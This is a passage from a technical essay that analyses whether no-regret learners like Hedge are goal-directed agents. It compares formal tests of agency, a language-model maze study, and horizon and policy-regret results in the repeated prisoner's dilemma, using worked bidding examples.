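| Bidder using Hedge | In the auctions themselves | Real rivals | The scores, after every auction |
| Libratus | Before the match, during hands and overnight | Simulated players | Calculations in the current hand, and the choice of bet sizes to study overnight |
| Pluribus | Before the match and during hands | Simulated players | Calculations in the current hand |

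The bidder learns from its rivals but never looks ahead, whereas Pluribus looks several moves ahead within a hand but learns nothing lasting from its opponents. Anyone who asked only whether a system minimizes regret would classify them the same way.

Poker also suits Drexler's separation unusually well. The rules are fixed, so a simulated hand is as good as a real one, whereas an advertiser can't simulate rivals whose budgets and valuations it doesn't know. Even in games with fixed rules, a strategy prepared in advance may not keep winning. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned with practice to beat the programs that had defeated top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

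### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that judging whether a system is an agent depends on several choices, including where to draw the system's boundary. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that each depends on a commitment the observer has to make. Together these commitments form a "reference frame".

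The first condition is that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. For a learner built on a neural network, the system could include the random number generator and every layer, or only the last few layers. This choice can change even basic quantities, such as the optimal policy.

The system must also be the source of its own actions. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. If the model of the bidder contains only the rivals' past bids and the program's next bid, the rivals appear to be the whole cause of that bid. If it also contains the program's scores and random draw, more of the cause lies inside the program.

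The third condition, having a goal, is hard to apply because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, for example, fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and the formal tests of goal pursuit are meant to provide one.

Finally, the system must adapt. The original bidder seems to adapt, unlike its frozen copy. But the original's code, like the copy's, always maps a given history of rewards to the same probabilities. An observer who counts only changes in that mapping as adaptation will find none in either program.

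Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose a good frame. They describe the choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong for practical purposes. Police could measure a car's speed relative to anything, but they measure it relative to the road because that is where the pedestrians are. Drexler is concerned with whether people can inspect and correct what an AI system does. For that purpose, the sensible boundary encloses everything that acts or changes between one human check and the next.

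For Pluribus, the part to judge is the blueprint and the calculation during hands. For the ordinary bidder, it is the whole program and its scores for as long as the advertiser leaves it alone. For the bidder with a nightly release, it is one day's fixed probabilities, provided that someone actually examines each release. A second program that automatically rewrites the reward formula would also be included. The firm is excluded only if someone there watches closely enough to use the off switch in time.

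A judge should therefore write down the four commitments before giving a verdict, along with the time between human checks. For the bidder, two such records might look like this:

| Entry | Action rule in one auction | Whole program, unchecked for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Lines 2 and 3, with the scores as input | All five lines and the scores, with the advertiser and the reward formula outside |
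| Variables used to find the source of the bid | Scores, random draw, bid | Rivals' bids, scores, random draw, bid |
| When a goal counts as meaningful | When it predicts behaviour better than "it repeats its usual bid" | The same |
| What counts as adaptation | A change in the bidding probabilities during the period judged | The same |
| Time between human checks | One auction | One month |
| Verdict on adaptation | Absent | Present |

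Given these entries, the action rule fails the fourth condition, so it isn't an agent in Abel and colleagues' sense. The whole program passes that condition, and it qualifies if a goal predicts its behaviour well enough.

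## Testing whether the learner pursues a goal

Whether a goal predicts the bidder's behaviour well enough depends on how else one could predict it. "She wants the last slice" is a much simpler way to predict a person than a detailed account of her brain, but five lines of code are enough to predict Hedge without mentioning goals. Researchers have proposed several formal tests of goal pursuit, and these give conflicting results for Hedge. Hedge is simple enough that one can work out most of the results by hand.

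### Predicting the bidder from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways of predicting what a system will do. One can take the physical stance and reason from the system's construction and the laws of physics, or take the intentional stance and assume that the system has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. For Dennett, anything that people can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact to find. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that this makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer, which many people will find hard to accept.

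Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts whatever actions would serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions jointly gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ the same for the device descriptions, then an observer who starts out undecided should conclude

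$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One experiment tested whether a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons was better explained as an agent pursuing a goal or as a device following simple reactions. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because few simple reactions would have got it there. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another counted as an agent only when the calculation allowed goals to change partway.

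The same comparison works for the bidder, again using the 1,000 auctions after its rival moved from 5 cents to 7. The bidder enters these auctions with scores of 0, 400 and 200 for its bids of 3, 6 and 8. A description's "surprise" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, so lower is better. The first two descriptions below use the best-fitting rate of mistakes.

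| Description of the bidder | Expected surprise over 1,000 auctions |
|---|---|
| It wants cents, knows that the rival bids 7, and makes occasional mistakes | 395 |
| It wants cents, expects the bid with the best record to stay the best, and makes occasional mistakes | 83 |
| It runs the five lines of code with a learning rate of 0.05 | 33 |

The goal alone predicts the bidder's behavior badly, because the bidder spends about 100 auctions on a bid that earns nothing. Adding a belief about which bid is best helps a great deal. The predictions could improve further if the description also specified the bidder's mistakes, by saying that the odds of choosing a worse bid shrink exponentially as its deficit grows. But that is the rule in lines 2 and 3, so the best description in terms of goals ends up restating the code.

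The remaining gap of 50 between the last two rows is also smaller than it looks. In the most general version of the method, each extra bit in a description halves its weight. A gap of 50 corresponds to 72 bits, or nine characters of program text, so the outcome could depend on the choice of programming language. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" for a similar reason, since "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". Hedge is a similarly close case. Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, yet a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while a description of it as trying to win is short. So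 this test favours calling a system an agent when its mechanism takes much longer to describe than its goal, whether or not it plans or learns.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this test. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, no description can be much shorter than a plain list of what it does. The test is also based only on what the system did, so it can count an accidental effect as a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would have sat there just the same in a wider pipe.

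### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues' definition is meant to exclude the rock. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would choose differently once its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese usually on the right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way to the one it chose. An experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, gives the mouse many trials under the new conditions, and checks whether it now chooses differently. Changing the conditions for only one trial wouldn't be a fair test, because the mouse would have no chance to learn of the change.

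Two further checks identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse is an agent, it should stop adapting when its choices no longer affect anything downstream. It should also stop adapting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, which would show that position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

Suppose the bidding program has settled on 6 cents against a rival who bids 5. The platform then starts refunding 4 cents to anyone who wins with a bid of 8, so a bid of 8 earns 6 cents while a bid of 6 still earns 4. The live program moves to 8, and the frozen copy, which lacks line 5, stays at 6. If every bid earned the same amount, the three scores would rise equally and the live program would stop changing its probabilities. If winning and losing paid the same, it would stop responding to changes in which bids win. The program therefore adapts to the reward, or more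 exactly to the number that line 5 adds to the scores, and winning is a means to that reward. If the platform changed the real payments but kept reporting the old ones, the program would carry on as before.

So the live learner passes the test. The frozen copy fails on its own but passes when considered together with the process that set its scores. Kenton and colleagues treat two other cases the same way. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen usually fails on its own, but the training process passes. They think it is often right to include the process that created a system when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

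The test can give the wrong result if it ends too early. Suppose the bidder has spent 10,000 auctions facing a rival who bids 5. Its score for bidding 6 is then 20,000 cents ahead of its score for bidding 8. After the refund begins, the gap closes by 2 cents per auction, so the bidder needs 10,000 more auctions before it switches to 8. A tester who watched only the first 1,000 of these would wrongly conclude that it doesn't adapt.

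The result also depends on what counts as one trial. If a trial is a single auction, Hedge adapts between trials. If a trial is an advertising campaign, with the scores reset to zero at the start of each, Hedge applies the same function of past rewards in every campaign, so it fails the test. Abel and colleagues described this kind of dependence on the observer's frame.

Dividing the system too finely can also hide a goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor follows those estimates. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent suggests that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward, because the critic aims only at accuracy. But the two components together do influence it. Judging line 5 of Hedge apart from lines 2 and 3 would be the same mistake.

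Researchers had proposed a content recommender that would maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it has that incentive depends on how the model is made. If engineers fit the model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will alter the model, and through it the recommender's policy. The same applies to a bidder that scores its bids by a forecast of customers' spending, if someone keeps refitting the forecast to the spending of customers who have seen its advertisements.

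### Scoring the evidence for a goal

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prefer a matter of degree, and their measure returns to Dennett's idea of prediction. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One begins with a candidate goal $U$, such as cheese or cents. For each level of success that a system could reach on $U$, one constructs the most random behaviour that reaches exactly that level. These model behaviours, the set $\Pi_U$, cover everything from incompetence to perfection while assuming as little else as possible. The score of the observed behaviour $\pi$ is

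$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{observations}) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the decisions $D$ and $|D|$ is the number of options in each. The first logarithm measures how well the best model behaviour predicts the real choices. The second subtracts what a uniformly random guess would achieve.

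In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A coin-flip guess has an average of $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

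Hedge fits this measure almost perfectly. For a single decision, the model behaviours choose each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected reward})$, where a larger $\beta$ means greater competence. Hedge uses the same formula, but with $\eta$ times the option's total past reward in the exponent. If action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0, Hedge with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$ behaves like the model with a $\beta$ that grows by 0.05 each round.

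| Probability of the better action | Rounds needed | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | about 28 | 0.19 |
| 99% | about 92 | 0.64 |

So the same code can score anything from zero to nearly 0.69, depending on when someone measures it. That is reasonable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because in round 1 nobody watching the program's choices could tell what it was for.

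MEG can fail to detect skill in games where good play looks random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. The right strategy is to show each side half the time at random, since an opponent can exploit anything else. MEG gives uniformly random play a score of zero, so a player who has mastered the game scores the same as one who ignores it and picks at random. Against an opponent who plays 50/50, every strategy earns the same on average, so even a player who always shows heads scores zero.

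A tester can get around this by changing how the opponent plays. Suppose the opponent starts showing heads 60% of the time. Matching pays 1, so the matching player now earns an average of 0.6 a round from heads and 0.4 from tails. If heads and tails have equal cumulative payoffs when the change begins, a Hedge player with a learning rate of 0.05 will typically play heads 80% of the time after about 140 rounds, and its goal-directedness score will have risen to 0.19. A player that chooses by flipping a coin will still score zero.

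The measure also gives misleading results for the frozen copy. Against a rival who bids 5, the copy nearly always makes the unique best bid, 6, so it scores about $\ln 3 = 1.10$, the maximum for three options, even though it failed the causal test. When the rival moves to 7, bids of 3 and 6 both earn nothing, and the copy keeps bidding 6. The model that best predicts the copy is now one that avoids reward by choosing at random between 3 and 6. It predicts the copy's bid with probability one half, which gives a score of $\ln\frac{1}{2} - \ln\frac{1}{3} = 0.41$. This score suggests that the copy is trying to avoid reward, although its behavior hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure treats minimizing a goal as just as directed as maximizing it, and they suggest adding a minus sign when performance is worse than random. They also acknowledge that scores can change with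 circumstances, and think that combining their measure with interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might help to separate true goals from accidental ones.

Scores are also hard to compare across learners because the maximum depends on the number of options. It is $\ln k$ for $k$ options, so a bidder with 1,000 possible bids could score up to 6.9. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of pursuing it. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot on a windy clifftop had to reach a goal area. Enlarging the area from one square to four lowered the score of the optimal behaviour from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of moving would have succeeded.

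Finally, the result depends on which outcomes the tester includes. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the tester may invent a goal to fit. And if an action affects a target only through an intermediate variable, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the system scores at least as high on the intermediate variable as on the target. For example, a bidder that scores well on cents will score at least as well on "who wins and at what price". MEG doesn't show which of these the bidder is ultimately after, but the causal test can, because it cuts the link between them.

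### A preference that persists

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, when it could just as well have preferred the opposite. The definition also requires a persistent state, because the agent has to keep track of which outcome it has chosen to pursue. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities does not, because its training objective follows from the observations alone, but it does have a preference if its designers count errors on one class twice as heavily.

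The definition comes without a measuring procedure, but for Hedge we can inspect the code. The reward formula favours some outcomes over others, and this preference is arbitrary in the required sense because a minus sign would reverse it. The preference also persists, since the formula stays in place for the whole run. The scores only record which actions have earned reward under that formula. If someone erased them, the program would start again and, against the same rival, return to the same bid. On a literal reading, the bidder therefore meets the definition.

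Whether a no-regret learner has a goal by Bengio and colleagues' criterion depends on its reward as well as its algorithm. Suppose the actions are two weather forecasters, and each one's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. One forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, and it rained. With a learning rate of 1, Hedge's weights are $e^{\ln 0.8} = 0.8$ and $e^{\ln 0.5} = 0.5$, or 62% and 38% after scaling. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for each forecaster being right, if both were equally likely at the start. A program that uses these weights to average the forecasts is updating on evidence, and by the criterion it has no goal. A program that applies the same update to rewards in cents does have one.

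The criterion is easy to satisfy. A spam filter that treats blocking a legitimate email as worse than letting spam through has a preference, and its settings persist. Bengio and colleagues think a goal-directed agent is dangerous only if it also has intelligence and the means to act.

Legal concepts of intent require more. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averaging the scores to assign a level from 0 to 4. A generous judge might give the bidder 4 for purpose and 4 for coherence, but it anticipates nothing and starts no tasks of its own. With zeros on the other three criteria, it averages 1.6, which is level 1. If the judge also gave it 4 for temporal commitment because it keeps bidding through disruptions, it would average 2.4 and reach level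 2. Nobody has yet validated the scale, and this case suggests that judges would need more precise instructions.

### Doubts about measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Several of their examples concern goals that behaviour cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They object that MEG is zero in this case whatever the mouse does, so the zero does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is true, but it does little to undermine a measure meant only to report evidence.

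Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. The goal of a bidder that nearly always bids 6 is unclear in the same way. If nobody has watched it at a weekend, its behaviour fits both the goal of earning cents and the goal of earning cents on weekdays. For Hedge, we can settle such questions by reading the reward formula. Nobody can simply read off the formula for a large neural network, and more observation will rule out some candidate goals but always leave others.

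They also point out that the usual causal diagrams describe one agent in an environment that does not respond to it. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for regret minimizers, which people use because their opponents respond. The scores above are all for a rival with a fixed bid or a fixed mixture. Against a rival that is also learning, the candidate goal no longer determines a single best action, and the tester must also assume something about how the rival reacts.

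Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside the system may not help either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion, because a method that examined the networks as they ran might have succeeded. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. They can still accept such scores as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. The different verdicts on the frozen copy support their conclusion.

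### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made further progress by examining a working system's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in text versions of small mazes. They trained separate small networks to decode the model's estimates of where it, the goal and the walls were from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

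Judged by its behaviour alone, the model did well but made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The model reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

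The decoded maps were blurred, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to these maps. Many failures therefore look like the pursuit of the right goal with a faulty picture of the maze. Chance must account for part of the figure, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to a given square. In the most crowded mazes, where fewer moves are right, the figure fell to 37.4%.

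The researchers could also decode some of the model's upcoming moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned, a decoder identified its next move 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. But the researchers mostly failed to change the model's moves by altering these activations. This worked only when they altered all layers at once, at particular places in the text, so it is unclear whether the model uses the maps that the decoders found.

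For Hedge, the same comparison needs no decoder, because the three scores are the program's entire record of the auctions. In the 1,000 auctions against a rival bidding 7, the program makes about 100 wrong bids. About 93 of them are bids of 6 made while 6 still has the highest score. Those bids were right according to the scores, but the scores were out of date. The scores also cause the bids, since line 2 reads them. Someone who saw only the losing bids might have concluded that the program was not pursuing money.

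### Why a thermostat passes some of the tests

The table applies the four main tests to an ordinary thermostat and both versions of the bidder. The thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

| Test | Thermostat | Frozen copy | Live bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal against mechanism (Orseau and colleagues) | On the knife edge | Device, since "it bids 6" is as short as any goal | On the knife edge |
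| Adapting to changed effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Fails, unless the designers count as part of it | Fails, unless its training counts as part of it | Passes, if each auction is one trial |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0.69, the maximum, while the heater works | About 1.10, the maximum, while the rival bids 5 | Rises from 0 toward 1.10 |
| Persistent preference (Bengio and colleagues) | Passes, through its temperature setting | Doubtful, since it has lost its reward formula | Passes, through its reward formula |

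Like the mouse that always finds the cheese, the thermostat gets its maximum score on MEG because it has two options and always takes the one that is right for the situation. It also has a persistent preference, which someone set by turning a dial. Neither test takes into account how the system came to select the right action. In the thermostat's case, an engineer worked out in advance which action would be right.

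The causal test brings out the main difference between a thermostat and a Hedge program, which is whether the machine changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects. Suppose a Hedge program controls the heater and chooses between two rules, "switch on when the room is cold" and "switch on when the room is warm". Its reward each hour is higher the closer the room is to 20 degrees, and it can work out what the other rule would have earned. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat will keep making a cold room colder. The Hedge program will do the same for a while and then change to the other rule, without anyone telling it about the wiring.

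Passing the causal test therefore shows that the learner learns for itself which of its actions bring reward, and relearns this if it changes. This is a form of goal pursuit, and it justifies predicting that the bidder will work around a rival who blocks its usual bid. But a program that picks between two rules and never considers the next hour could also pass. Drexler is concerned with agents that give weight to later consequences, and none of the four tests, as applied here, measured whether the learner gives them any.

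## How far ahead the learner looks

A system's horizon is how far ahead it weighs the effects of its present action. This is separate from how long the system keeps running. A thermostat can run for thirty years while responding only to the current temperature, and a chess program may search many moves ahead even if it shuts down after one game.

Hedge's guarantee takes the opponent's moves as given, so the total reward is a sum of separate rounds, and the action in one round doesn't affect the reward in another. In reinforcement learning, an action can change later rewards, so reaching the highest total may require accepting a smaller reward now. People often say that a no-regret learner "maximizes cumulative reward", which obscures this difference. The two objectives agree whenever actions have no later effects, so distinguishing them requires a game in which present and later reward conflict.

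### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, which are the same for both players:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0.0 |
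| Learner defects | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In a single round, defecting always scores higher than cooperating, by 0.4 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector. But two cooperators get 0.6 each, while two defectors get only 0.2 each.

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 0.4 now and loses 0.6 in the next round. A player who weights each round more than two-thirds as heavily as the one before should therefore cooperate until the last round.

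Hedge gives the next round no weight. It credits each action with what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move, so the score for defecting grows by at least 0.2 more than the score for cooperating every round. With a learning rate of 0.05, Hedge defects 99% of the time after about 400 rounds, and its opponent, tit-for-tat, defects in return. Over 10,000 rounds Hedge earns about 2,030, while steady cooperation would have earned 6,000.

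Yet Hedge's external regret is only about 14, because defecting every time against the moves tit-for-tat actually made would have earned only about 14 more. Steady cooperation has an external regret of 4,000, because defecting against 10,000 cooperative moves would have earned 10,000 instead of 6,000. Hedge therefore has much lower external regret than the steady cooperator, even though it earned a third as much.

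The same thing happens with any no-regret learner. Each round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the regret against always defecting, so a learner with a regret of $R$ has cooperated in at most $5R$ rounds. If its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, it must end up defecting nearly all the time.

Poor earnings don't prove that a learner ignores punishment, since it might have considered the punishment and still preferred the immediate gain. A better test is to replace tit-for-tat with an opponent who always cooperates. A patient planner would cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against the new opponent, who never retaliates. Hedge defects against both. Its probability of defecting reaches 99% sooner against the new opponent, after about 230 rounds, but only because that opponent's past moves gave defection a larger lead.

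If two copies of Hedge have the same record of past moves, they have the same scores and so choose their next moves with the same probabilities. This holds even if one copy now faces tit-for-tat and the other faces an opponent who will cooperate whatever it does. In the causal test discussed earlier, Hedge adapted when the immediate reward of its actions changed. Here only the later consequences change, and Hedge does not respond to them, so it is myopic, with a horizon of one round.

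The diagnostic is less conclusive when a learner that might be able to plan defects against both opponents, because it may not have had time to learn how tit-for-tat reacts.

### A ladder of comparators

Whether low regret requires a learner to consider the future depends on the comparator. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the learner's reward in round $t$ if it has taken those actions, including the effect of the opponent's reactions, and write $a_{1:t}$ for the list of actions. Each kind of regret below is the total in the second column minus the learner's total reward. The last two columns give this regret over the 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat.

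| Regret | Comparator's total reward | Hedge | Steady cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | $\max_a \sum_t r_t(a_{1:t-1}, a)$ | 14 | 4,000 |
| Swap | $\max_\phi \sum_t r_t(a_{1:t-1}, \phi(a_t))$ | 14 | 4,000 |
| Policy | $\max_a \sum_t r_t(a,\dots,a)$ | 3,970 | 0 |
| Repeated policy | $\max_{\hat\pi \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(\hat\pi_1,\dots,\hat\pi_t)\right]$ | 3,970 | 0.4 |
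| Best policy with states | $\max_\pi \sum_t V^\pi(R(\pi))$ | 3,970 | 0.4 |

In external regret, the comparator's action $a$ replaces only the current move, and the earlier moves $a_{1:t-1}$ remain the learner's own. Swap regret uses a rule $\phi$ that gives a replacement for each action, such as "defect whenever I cooperated". This protects against some forms of exploitation (see the discussion of predictability), but swap regret also leaves the earlier moves in place. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison is odd when opponents react, because it imagines the learner playing a different move while the opponent still responds to the real ones. A learner could even achieve low external regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

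Policy regret, proposed as a replacement for standard regret, is the first of the two to include the learner's effect on the future. The comparator's action replaces the learner's in every round, and the opponent's reactions change accordingly. Always cooperating therefore gets credit for the cooperation it would have drawn from the opponent.

Policy regret still compares the learner only with constant behaviour. In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh (2022) give an example with essentially two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 unless the learner also used it in the previous round. A learner that alternates gets 1 every round. A learner that repeats one action gets 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, but it has no policy regret, because repeating the other action would have given the same total.

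Liu and colleagues' repeated policy regret allows the comparator to be any strategy $\hat\pi$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of strategies that respond to the history of play and change slowly over time. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players each have a regret of at most 0.4, however long they play, because their only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round.

In the last row, the comparator is the best policy in an environment that has a state, such as an advertiser's remaining budget. Here $t$ counts episodes, $V^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, and $R(\pi)$ is the opponent's settled response to $\pi$. The table treats the whole game as one episode. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses this definition for settings where the learner sees only part of the state. Malik and colleagues note that comparing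 a learner with every possible policy is equivalent to the usual performance measure in reinforcement learning.

An opponent who remembers the last $m$ moves can also be modeled this way, with each possible sequence of $m$ moves as a state. The number of states grows exponentially with $m$, so ten actions and a memory of six moves already give a million states. Malik and colleagues show that this exponential difficulty is sometimes unavoidable. An opponent can act like a combination lock, rewarding the learner only after one particular sequence of moves, which leaves the learner little choice but to try the combinations.

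### Holding an action long enough to see the reaction

A learner can account for its effect on the future without forecasting it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take a bandit algorithm such as Exp3, repeat each action it chooses for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, and then report the average reward to the algorithm as if the batch were one round. With batches of ten rounds, the average rewards against tit-for-tat are as follows.

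| Previous batch | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Defected | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Cooperation now has the higher payoff in both rows, so the learner learns to cooperate. It still has no model of the opponent and doesn't account for how its choice will affect the next batch. The designer has extended the learner's horizon from one round to ten by making each choice last longer. If the opponent waited fifty rounds before retaliating, the learner would not link the retaliation to the choice that caused it.

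The nightly update considered earlier does not have this effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would credit defection with 1.0 for every round in which both players cooperated. The method needs a bandit algorithm because the learner must rely on the rewards it actually received.

If the opponent remembers at most $m$ moves, and the batch is longer than that, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau,$$

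where $R(J)$ is the algorithm's bound on external regret over $J$ rounds. Longer batches raise $\tau R(T/\tau)$, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. They lower $Tm/\tau$, which covers the rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. The final $\tau$ allows for an incomplete batch at the end.

When Exp3 has two actions and faces an opponent who remembers one move, playing in batches of ten gives a policy regret bound of about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.2 per round. Over a million rounds, with batches of 47, the bound is about 0.043 per round. Hedge's policy regret against tit-for-tat stays near 0.4 per round however long they play. But the batched learner's bound grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, faster than the usual bound on external regret, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000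 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, show why a bandit learner can't generally avoid this penalty. Suppose each switch between two actions adds 1 to the learner's loss. Over a million rounds, both actions' losses drift up and down together at random, but one is always lower by 0.01. A learner that stays with one action sees only the drift and can't tell whether it has the better action. It needs on the order of 10,000 switches to find out, and these add about as much loss as staying with the worse action throughout. They also prove that an opponent who remembers two moves can force regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even on a learner that sees the reward of every action. These proofs let the losses drift over time. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, established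 that $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for bandit learners against opponents with bounded memory.

A learner can do better if it knows more about how the opponent reacts. Arora assumes that the opponent follows a fixed rule, has bounded memory and responds similarly to similar policies. The algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment and the opponent that fit the data so far, and picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable one. It follows that policy until the data contradict the model or a time limit runs out. Its policy regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, but unlike batching, it needs a world model.

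### What no learner can guarantee

No method achieves low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. In a two-action version of Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, the learner must choose one of the actions with a probability of at least one half in the first round. An opponent who knows the algorithm can give no reward forever if the learner starts with that action, and a reward of 1 per round if it starts with the other. The learner then loses at least half of the available reward on average, but its external regret is zero because its actions make no difference after the first round. A permanent account ban works in much the same way, and batching does not help after the decisive move.

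An opponent with a short memory can still hold such a grudge. Liu and colleagues describe one whose early moves depend on what the learner did. In every later round it copies its own previous move, so it keeps the grudge while remembering only one round at a time. They therefore require the influence of older moves to fade exponentially. They must also restrict the comparator, because one that could change freely every round could match any sequence of coin flips, which no learner can do.

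Low external regret and low policy regret can also be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents with bounded memory, any sequence of play with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. Tit-for-tat with the payoffs above is such an opponent. Every cooperative move adds at least 0.2 to external regret. A run of $\ell$ defections followed by a return to cooperation earns $0.4\ell - 0.2$ less than cooperating throughout, which adds at least 0.2 per defection to policy regret. Apart from a small correction for the final rounds, the two regrets must therefore add up to at least 0.2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, at least one of them is about 1,000 or more.

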